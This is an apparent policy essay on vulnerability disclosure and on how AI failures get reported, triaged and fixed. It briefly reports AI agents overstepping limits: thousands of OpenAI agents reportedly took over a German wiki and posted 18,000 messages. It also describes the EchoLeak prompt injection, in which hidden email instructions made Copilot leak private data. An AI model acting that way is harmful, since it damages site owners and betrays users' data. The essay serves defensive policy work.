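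Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made a longer deadline famous. From 2014 it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, and Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk to keep to a deadline. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a patch.

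People also needed to know when they were discussing the same flaw, because two security products might list it under different names. In September 1999 MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, published the first Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gave each of 321 flaws a single identifier. Today many vendors assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. Most of the industry depends on the list, but it had a funding scare in 2025, and American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that security leaders called it "weirdly fragile".

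Two international standards followed. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) covers how a vendor investigates and repairs a reported flaw, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) covers how it receives reports and publishes the results. A vendor can easily set up a reporting page without assigning engineers to investigate and repair the flaws. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote both standards, compares this to "an organism without a digestive system" in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*.

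The newest official advice is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. It advises vendors to publish a disclosure policy, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and avoid confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing. It sets no standard deadline and leaves vendors and researchers to adjust the period between them. Moussouris criticizes it for omitting ISO/IEC 30111. Its most useful advice for a vendor with five employees is probably that a national response team can stand in for the vendor's own disclosure program.

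### One flaw in several programs

A recent case shows who does what in coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), published on November 16, describes a flaw in several archive and packaging tools for Apple computers. The Mac's file system can treat "ß" and "ss" as the same letters. If a tool is set never to overwrite a file called "strasse.cfg", an attacker can give it one called "straße.cfg". The tool compares the names byte by byte, finds that they differ and accepts the file, which the Mac then writes over the protected one.

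Several vendors have assigned CVE numbers and issued patches. If a researcher had first found the mistake in one vendor's tool, the work would normally go like this, according to CISA's guidance and CERT/CC's own rules for taking cases:

1. The researcher proves the flaw with as little intrusion as possible, and sends the vendor a demonstration and an account of the likely harm.
2. The vendor replies within two or three business days and judges how serious the flaw is. It should keep these reports apart from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them.
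3. CERT/CC may step in if the vendor goes silent, typically for about two weeks, or if the flaw affects several vendors, as here. It contacts the other vendors and helps everyone agree on a date.
4. Each vendor writes a patch, lets the researcher test it, and searches its other code for the same mistake.
5. Each vendor assigns a CVE number, or asks an authorized body for one.
6. The vendors and CERT/CC publish the affected versions, the severity and the repair.
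7. The customer installs the patch.

Specialists handle everything except the last step, which may fall to a receptionist.

### Do deadlines speed up patches?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The study combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the details became public. Disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

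*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. This effect is large. If an unpatched flaw has a 2% chance of being patched each day, half of such flaws will be patched after about 34 days. Multiplying the daily chance by 2.37 cuts this to about 14 days, though patches did not necessarily arrive that much sooner in every case.

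A reanalysis makes the result look less certain. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, uses the researchers' released data, which covers 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws known only to the vendor. The post suggests that severe flaws tended to be reported privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that private disclosure made patches about 35% slower.

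But the post's interpretation of its model seems wrong. The model estimates the chance that a patch appears, so a positive number means a faster patch, and the average effect of private disclosure is positive. The numbers for open-source products are also positive, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that those products were patched faster. On this reading, for a flaw of average severity, private disclosure went with faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The post's author calls the quality of the model "very poor", so it does not overturn the published finding, but it does suggest that the answer depends a good deal on the year and the method.

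None of this tests a deadline directly. Arora and colleagues measured what happened once a flaw was public, but a deadline is also meant to make vendors act beforehand, under the threat of publication. Rushing a patch can also make it worse. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that chooses how long to protect a vendor from publication, and treats that choice as affecting both the quality and the speed of the patch. The prospect of publication probably hurries many vendors, but nobody has measured by how much for today's software.

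### More flaws than people can fix

A deadline helps when a vendor could fix flaws faster but prefers not to. In 2026, many maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that the year's total of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but because the total has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too.

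AI finds flaws much faster than people repair them. In July, Moussouris noted that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws reported through Anthropic's AI-driven search. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a later count by VulnCheck of 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The fixed share was about 6% in July and 4% in the later count. The counts may use different definitions, and Moussouris complained that Anthropic's public dashboard was out of date. The true numbers could therefore be better, but they would have to be much better to close the gap.

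Experts disagree about which step slows the work most. Moussouris argues that people still do most of the checking and fixing. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that worries about checking are "probably a bit outdated", because organizations have become better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Even if he is right, someone still has to write and install the patches, and for open-source software this is often done by volunteers.

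AI also weakens the case for long secrecy. Attackers can now use it to build an attack on a new flaw within minutes. In March the security firm Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days *after* attacks. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo may not reduce risk, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently. A 90-day wait is hard to defend if someone else is likely to find the flaw in the second week, but publishing that early is no better if the software's only maintainer has forty other reports to read.

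### Gold Eagle and VINCE-NT

The US government's answer is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. The Treasury leads it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. It is meant to check reports, remove duplicates, decide which patches matter most and keep participants from scanning the same software twice. According to ExecutiveGov, reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the platform where researchers, vendors and coordinators have worked together since 2020.

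Removing duplicates would help a maintainer who has received six reports of the same flaw. But participation is voluntary, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they choose. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have enough funded analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also doubts the choice of the Treasury, which lacks CERT/CC's decades of working relationships with researchers and vendors. The clearinghouse also overlaps with three private efforts that started at about the same time. Perhaps the most serious worry is that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target for thieves.

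CISA then moved its casework to a platform it hosts and manages itself. On September 17, it launched VINCE-NT to replace VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon had hosted with CISA's sponsorship. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists a simpler reporting form, better triage and more automated publishing among the promised improvements. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, asked CISA for details of the security improvements but had received no answer by publication.

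Since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. CERT/CC still accepts reports through an older system with almost the same name. Professional researchers will learn the difference quickly, but an occasional reporter could easily use the wrong system.

### Do the fixes reach small organizations?

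When customers install software themselves, a patch protects them only after they apply it. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected some 359,000 machines in under 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Arora and colleagues measured how long vendors took to release a patch, so even the fastest patches in their data may have gone uninstalled for months.

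Advisories do little for a small deployer. At this year's rate, a weekly list of new flaws would have more than 2,000 entries. CISA stopped publishing its weekly bulletin on September 28 (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*), but that probably matters little to a clinic manager. Gold Eagle doesn't offer the manager much either. Its clearinghouse was not open to the public, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*. The June order also tells CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, but that help is separate from the clearinghouse. Moussouris adds that no central body can rank patches in a way that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency alike. A small clinic, unlike a large hospital, has nobody to work out its own ranking.

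Small organizations do get fixes that require no action from them. Automatic updates can patch the receptionist's laptop overnight. If a product runs on the vendor's servers, as most AI products do, the vendor can repair it once for everyone. AI therefore has an advantage over traditional software in getting fixes to small customers, the step where disclosure has usually failed them.

### Where AI flaws differ

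Some AI flaws fit the existing disclosure system well. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to leak private data. EchoLeak fit the system because it involved an attacker, a security boundary and a vendor who could fix the flaw. Researchers reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

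The clinic's booking assistant, which told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was fine, is a much worse fit.

**One model sits behind many products.** CVD can handle flaws shared by several vendors, such as the file-name mistake on the Mac, where a coordinator could test each tool and list the ones that failed. But a flaw in a model may appear in one company's product and not in another's, because their hidden instructions differ. Telling thousands of vendors in advance would also make secrecy almost impossible, and CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many participants tend to leak. The developer could repair the model for everyone at once, but a change that helps one product can break another, and the clinic's trouble began with an upgrade.

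**The fault may be intermittent.** A researcher can show the Mac flaw with one file, and anyone with the same version will see the same result. The assistant's fault appears in only some attempts, so a useful report would have to include the full conversation, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Even if the vendor and the reporter agreed on every fact, they could disagree about whether one failure in fifty, or in five thousand, counts as a flaw.

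**A repair may be partial.** Suppose the vendor has 300 clinics as customers, each with 50 conversations about medicines a week, and cuts the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000. Dangerous answers would fall from 300 a week to 15. An advisory would need to give both rates and the tests behind them, because listing the flaw as "fixed" would be wrong and listing it as "not fixed" would hide most of the improvement.

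**A vendor may also repair a flaw without announcing it.** CISA and its partners discourage this, mainly because customers are less likely to install a patch if they don't know why it matters. With hosted AI, every customer gets the repair automatically, so a vendor may see no reason to announce it. But the repair protects only future patients, and the clinic needs the announcement so it can search old conversations for earlier patients at risk. Publication is therefore at least as important for AI as for ordinary software.

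**Many harms have nothing to do with security.** CISA and its partners define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, and nobody exploited the assistant. CERT/CC's form has fields for the access an attacker needs and the tools the reporter used. A nurse could describe the bruises and the bad advice but would have to leave those fields blank.

When there is no attacker, the main reason for secrecy also disappears. An intruder gains nothing from learning that a booking assistant makes mistakes about ibuprofen, but every other clinic that uses it could switch the feature off the same day. The vendor may reasonably ask for a day or two to check that the report is genuine. A wait of 45 or 90 days would mainly protect the vendor's reputation. Secrecy still makes sense for AI flaws that people could misuse, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. A disclosure system for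 AI would therefore need at least two timetables, and somebody to decide quickly which one applies.

### The 2024 proposal for flaw disclosure

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (October 2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee tried to adapt CVD to these differences. Their proposal covers flaws beyond security. Its main additions are an extended model card, a scope that can widen over time, an automated process for verifying reports, and an independent panel to settle disputes. A model card is a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They also planned a real-world pilot.

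The panel is the most valuable idea. In ordinary CVD, a vendor can reject a report by calling the behavior intended, and the reporter's main recourse is to publish. Outsiders can easily see who is right about a file-name flaw, but they often can't when a fault appears in one conversation out of fifty, so an independent judgment would be more useful there. The panel could judge the behavior against the model card. If the card stated that a model was suitable for questions about medicines, one dangerous answer in fifty would clearly contradict it.

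In the clinic's case, the danger came from the combination of the model, the vendor's instructions and a leaflet, so a card for the model alone could be accurate while the finished product was dangerous. The vendor would also need a card for the booking assistant, and would have to revise it whenever the developer changed the model. A vendor with five employees may not manage this, and has some reason to promise as little as possible on the card.

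Automated verification has limits too, since somebody who understands drug interactions must still decide which replies are dangerous. The panel would also need money, members with expertise in many fields, and a way to make companies accept its decisions. The proposal predates this year's surge in AI-generated reports, which could overwhelm a small panel within days. To limit its workload, the panel could hear only disputes in which a developer has rejected a report that the automated check confirmed. But a nurse would probably need help to get a report that far, because she has only one bad conversation and no access to the model's settings. *FLARE-AI*, the 2026 reporting system, is meant to make that first report easier.

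## Where can an AI failure be reported, and does a report bring help?

Before they built FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems through which people can report AI flaws and incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academic researchers, nine worked for AI developers, and most of the rest came from incident databases, safety groups, security coordinators and companies that run bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). The organizations included no clinic, shop or primary school, so the study is a better guide to the needs of a security researcher than to those of a receptionist.

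### Twelve reporting systems

In the table below, a reporting system "shares" reports if its operator has a process for passing them to others, such as an affected company or a government. AVID and AIAAIC are public collections of AI failures, and 0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty for AI.

| System | What it accepts | Fields (compulsory) | Anonymous? | Shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No |
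| OpenAI, bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 7 (4) | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes |
| MITRE | Incidents, mainly attacks | 53 (15) | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 (6) | No | No |
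| Mozilla 0DIN | All types, with limits on incidents | 10 (9) | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All types | 19 (7) | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | All types | 10 (9) | No | No |
| OECD | All types | 29 (7) | No | Yes |

Only three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports, and eight share the reports they receive. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. People are more likely to finish a short form, but it may not give the recipient enough detail to act.

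Longpre and colleagues found five problems with reporting systems. First, people can't find the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or MITRE. Second, the scope of each system is hard to work out. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bug program. Third, the forms collect different information and often omit what a recipient needs. Fourth, there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so a careful reporter has to fill in several forms. Fifth, few systems include a warning that sending evidence of AI-generated child sexual abuse images may itself be a crime.

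A small deployer has fewer choices than the table suggests. The clinic can't use most of the systems run by developers and security bodies, because nobody attacked its booking assistant. The OECD's entry is a framework that some governments use among themselves, and it has no public form. Mozilla's program is for bug hunters. That leaves AVID, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, none of which has a process for passing a report to a company that could fix the problem.

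### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw or incident. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the later questions depend on the first two answers, so a nurse reporting bad advice about ibuprofen does not have to describe an attacker. Six fields are required, and people can fill in up to 30.

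The software then suggests recipients. If the report names a model, the suggestions include its developer, along with suitable security coordinators and databases. The person chooses which recipients to use, and the software sends each a copy in a format the recipient's systems can read. The software keeps no copy by default, and the person can instead download the report and send it by hand. The design also lets recipients send back progress updates, which would address the old complaint that reports to CERT/CC disappeared.

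Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the launch of FLARE-AI on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was then a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download.

An AI failure can be reported through CERT/CC's case platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI security team review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. A report to CERT/CC alone may not be enough, though, because CISA now acts only on reports sent to its own platform.

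Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. Their early testers were security researchers who refiled flaws they had already found. A clinic manager, however, may know only the brand name of the booking assistant. The manager can choose "unknown" for the model on the form, but then the software cannot suggest a developer. The vendor could rewrite the assistant's instructions but may be too small to be on the list of recipients.

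### What databases and monitors do with a report

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send it material, mostly news articles, and on human editors to decide what counts as an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database, drawn from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors who corresponded with the database's staff had simply read about an incident and passed the article on.

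The OECD monitor takes no reports from the public. Its software gathers clusters of news articles, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. It lists 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but it may count one event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots were implicated in self-harm, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

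MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is closer to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Since October 2024 it has taken reports of attacks on AI systems and shared anonymized versions with a trusted group of organizations. These could give a bank's security team early warning, but a shop owner would struggle with the reporting form's 53 fields and would probably not belong to the group that receives the warnings.

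Public databases also miss nearly everything that happens in private, so their counts don't show how large a problem is. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Using OpenAI's published figures and other sources, they estimated that about four million US conversations that year fit the same description. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Many of those conversations may have ended without injury.

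Between January and April 2026, the same researchers interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and later surveyed 44, many of whom they had interviewed. About nine in ten survey respondents wanted better ways to measure how serious different types of incident are and whether they are becoming more common. Beyond that, the most common request was for more incident data that people could filter to suit their own work. Mengesha and colleagues describe knowing which risks are growing as one of the hardest tasks, yet 23 of the 44 respondents gave it a 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 means "very easy". The researchers may have printed the scale the wrong way round.

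The participants were mostly specialists at banks, consultancies, universities and government. They want to see trends, but a clinic manager wants to know whether another clinic has had the same problem with the same product, and what fixed it. A database could provide that information if each entry recorded the product, the version and the remedy, but a news article rarely includes all three.

### What the law requires in December 2026

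Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws that specifically require AI incidents to be reported. Other laws, such as those on data breaches or medical devices, may also apply to an AI failure.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | By when | Small deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Neither bound nor directly served |
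| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Companies that supply high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | Served indirectly, if an authority investigates |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Organizations that use high-risk systems | The supplier, then national authorities | Immediately | Bound |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not bound, but may use a public channel |
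| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The state | 72 hours | Neither bound nor directly served |

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* identifies the delaying law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter.

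Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as its starting date. But the test for which systems are high-risk is in one of the delayed sections, so Article 73 will apply to almost nothing until that test takes effect. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* sets out the deadlines in the table. The two-day limit applies to widespread violations of fundamental rights and to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

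Article 26, which covers deployers, is in the delayed part and has no exemption for small organizations. From December 2027, a school that uses AI to grade exams or a small firm that uses it to screen job applicants will have to report a serious incident immediately to the supplier, and then to the authorities. Some deployers will also have to assess the risks to people's rights before they start using a system. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until January 15, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A shop's chatbot is not on the high-risk list, and a booking assistant probably isn't either, unless its purpose is to sort emergency patients.

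Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a reporting duty for powerful models that covers serious incidents and possible measures to correct them (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In a case from this year, the EU opened an investigation after thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit (Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026)).

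In September, the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI, but not when the report had arrived. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the takeover may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed has deadlines, but none for this kind of event. In another case, RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

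The duty gives the Commission some leverage. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they'd had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. But Article 55 doesn't entitle the people who run the wiki to a copy of the report or to any help removing 18,000 messages.

California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. Members of the public can report through the same state office as developers, but under the law they are expected to explain why the event qualifies. The office must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New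 York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and the state announced its next steps in November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

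New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow. It gives developers much less time to report an incident than California's usual 15 days, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires developers to make their incident reports public. A small deployer that relies on an affected model may therefore not learn about the incident.

### One report from a garden shop

Suppose a garden shop in California has a chatbot that a small vendor built on one of OpenAI's models. The chatbot tells a customer that a weedkiller is safe around pets, and the customer's dog falls seriously ill. The owner switches the chatbot off and reports the failure to three places.

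The AI Incident Database's form has only seven required fields, so the owner can finish it in an evening. But the database relies mostly on published articles, and no newspaper has written about the dog. The owner could post the story online and submit the post. If the editors accept it, the incident enters a public record, but the shop gets unwelcome publicity and the vendor may never see the entry.

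A report made through OpenAI's content form reaches a company that can change the model. But the owner has only a screenshot and doesn't know which version of the model the vendor used, and the fault may lie in the vendor's instructions to the model, which OpenAI can't rewrite. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms' questions and the operators' policies on sharing, but did not measure how often reports get a reply. The owner may get a useful answer, an automatic acknowledgment or nothing.

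People who report an incident through California's public channel are asked to explain why it qualifies, and a dog's illness does not qualify. A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission would fit better, but the commission does not resolve individual complaints. A shop owner in the EU could complain to a national authority, but only about a breach of the AI Act.

After filling out three forms, the owner still doesn't know which other customers received the same advice or whether the chatbot is safe to turn back on. The owner would have done better to spend the evening reading transcripts and calling customers with pets. The most useful report would have been to the vendor, which can look up the conversations and change the chatbot's instructions.

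### Reporting first or help first?

Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at Carnegie Mellon who advised the FLARE-AI team, makes a good case for better reporting. A coordinator who receives a report about one product can check whether other vendors have the same weakness, which the person who found the problem isn't doing. By extension, a response service without reports would not know which failures are common, which vendors to call or what kind of staff to hire. A reporting form is also far cheaper to run than a telephone line.

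The opposing view is that people report only where they get help. CERT/CC's early history fits this view. Administrators called for advice, and some stopped reporting when they got nothing back. The AI Incident Database offers no help, and a small group of volunteers supplies most of its material. But victims of AI failures may not know the database exists, since even AI researchers were often unaware of the reporting channels open to them.

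Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a failure and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the failures that reached each filter got past it, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database.

A better form mainly helps with the reporting step. Raising that step from 50% to 80% would bring the total to 2.5 in 100. A person on the phone could also help a shop owner recognize the failure and save the transcript. If all three steps rose to 80%, the total would be 6.4 in 100. These percentages are invented, but the comparison holds as long as shop owners often fail to recognize the failure or save the transcript.

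Whether to require reports first or offer help first probably depends on who is reporting. A large developer has its own engineers and records and may prefer to keep quiet, so a legal duty to report makes sense even if reporting brings it no help. A small deployer has little reason to fill in a form that brings no help, so offering help is more likely to produce a report. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. A trade association could test it by giving some members only a form and others a form and a telephone number to call for help, then comparing how many reports each group files.

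Small deployers can get advice and file a report in the same call. When a nurse calls for advice about a patient's bruises, for example, the person who answers can fill in FLARE-AI's six compulsory fields while they talk.

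## What would an AI response center do that existing bodies do not?

If the nurse calls the booking assistant's vendor and nobody picks up, no outside body has the job of answering her. Many organizations now work on AI incidents, but most collect reports, write guidance or exchange warnings among specialists, and nearly all focus mainly on attackers.

### Seven functions and who performs them

FIRST, the international forum of response teams, publishes a catalog of services that a computer emergency team might offer, the *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019). It groups the services into five areas: monitoring, incidents, vulnerabilities, awareness of wider threats, and passing on knowledge. Incident management, for instance, includes accepting reports, analyzing evidence, helping with recovery and coordinating the people involved, according to a summary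 by Brazil's national response team, CERT.br (2019). FIRST does not expect any one team to offer every service.

A center for small deployers could skip monitoring, because vendors hold most of the records, and leave the search for new flaws to researchers. That leaves seven functions, which the table applies to the clinic whose assistant recommended ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. The last two columns leave out the product's vendor, whose help depends on the contract and goodwill. AISIRT is Carnegie Mellon's AI Security Incident Response Team, which works alongside CERT/CC.

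| Function | What it would mean for the clinic | Who does it after an attack | Who does it after a malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Someone answers the nurse and writes down what happened | AISIRT and CERT/CC; CISA | FLARE-AI; public databases |
| Triage | They recognize that other patients may be at risk today | AISIRT and CERT/CC; CISA | Nobody |
| First aid | They talk the manager through switching off, saving transcripts and finding other patients | National response teams, for some victims; private firms, for a fee | Nobody |
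| Technical diagnosis | An engineer replays the saved conversation | AISIRT, for the flaw; private firms, for a fee | Nobody |
| Contact with developers | The center reaches an engineer at the vendor and, if necessary, the developer | AISIRT and CERT/CC | FLARE-AI, for the few recipients it reaches directly |
| Warnings to others at risk | Other clinics with the same assistant hear about it that day | CERT/CC; ISACs | Nobody |
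| Published lessons | Other vendors learn to test questions that need two leaflets | CERT/CC; MITRE | Public databases, mostly from news articles |

The four empty cells are all in the last column, which covers malfunctions. After an attack, a small deployer may still struggle to get help, but somebody is responsible for providing it. After a malfunction, the clinic's report may enter a database without anyone judging how urgent it is, advising the manager, looking for the cause or warning other clinics. Nearly all the incidents that Brennen analyzed involved no attacker, so malfunctions may also be more common than attacks.

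For particular products, regulators do some of the work an AI response center would do. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, takes reports of malfunctioning medical devices and publicizes recalls, but a booking assistant usually doesn't qualify as a medical device.

The empty cells also make the published lessons worse. Violet Turri, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, compared AI incident records with those kept in aviation and cybersecurity. Turri found that the AI records rely on second-hand accounts and contain too little about the systems involved, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the program for its May workshop. A center that took the nurse's call would have a first-hand account and possibly the transcript.

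### American bodies that come close

The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) is the nearest thing to a response center for AI. Carnegie Mellon founded it in 2023 at the Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a remit that extends from "commerce and lifestyle platforms" to defense, which could include a clinic's chat window. But the university invites people to report attacks and vulnerabilities, and it mainly offers a repaired flaw in return. The team can issue a CVE number and a public note to tell other vendors and users about the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that its founders also wanted it to work out how AI incidents should be handled. This research would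 be very useful to a helpline, but AISIRT does not advertise one.

NIST comes closest to addressing malfunctions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams, including "fly-away kits", the portable gear that responders take to a site. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon announced that NIST and its AI center, CAISI, would start with two workstreams. One updates existing security guidance to cover attacks on AI. The other covers how to respond to misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. This second workstream addresses the right column of the table, but it will produce recommendations rather than a service, and those may not cover a case as small as one patient's bleeding.

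The same plan ordered an information sharing center for AI security threats, the AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was still going through the government and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials wanted to avoid copying what companies already had. The center does not appear to have opened since. A private group already uses the name AI-ISAC, so a manager who searches for the official center may find the wrong one.

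The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition of 120 organizations, has drafted guidelines called SAFE for sharing data on AI security incidents. Security Arsenal, a security company, expects them to specify which records to keep, such as model versions, prompts and tool calls (*Open Secure AI Alliance SAFE Guidelines*, 2026). This is partly guesswork about a draft. If it is right, vendors that follow the guidelines would at least have the records a clinic needs after a malfunction, even though the guidelines are about attacks.

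The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by large AI developers, also runs an exchange for information about threats. Its director, Chris Meserole, warned at the NIST workshop that people treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, and may therefore build mechanisms that serve their intended purpose poorly. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and reporting as a formal notice to an authority. By these definitions, the AI-ISAC, SAFE and the forum's exchange are all for sharing, so opening all three would still leave the nurse with no one to call.

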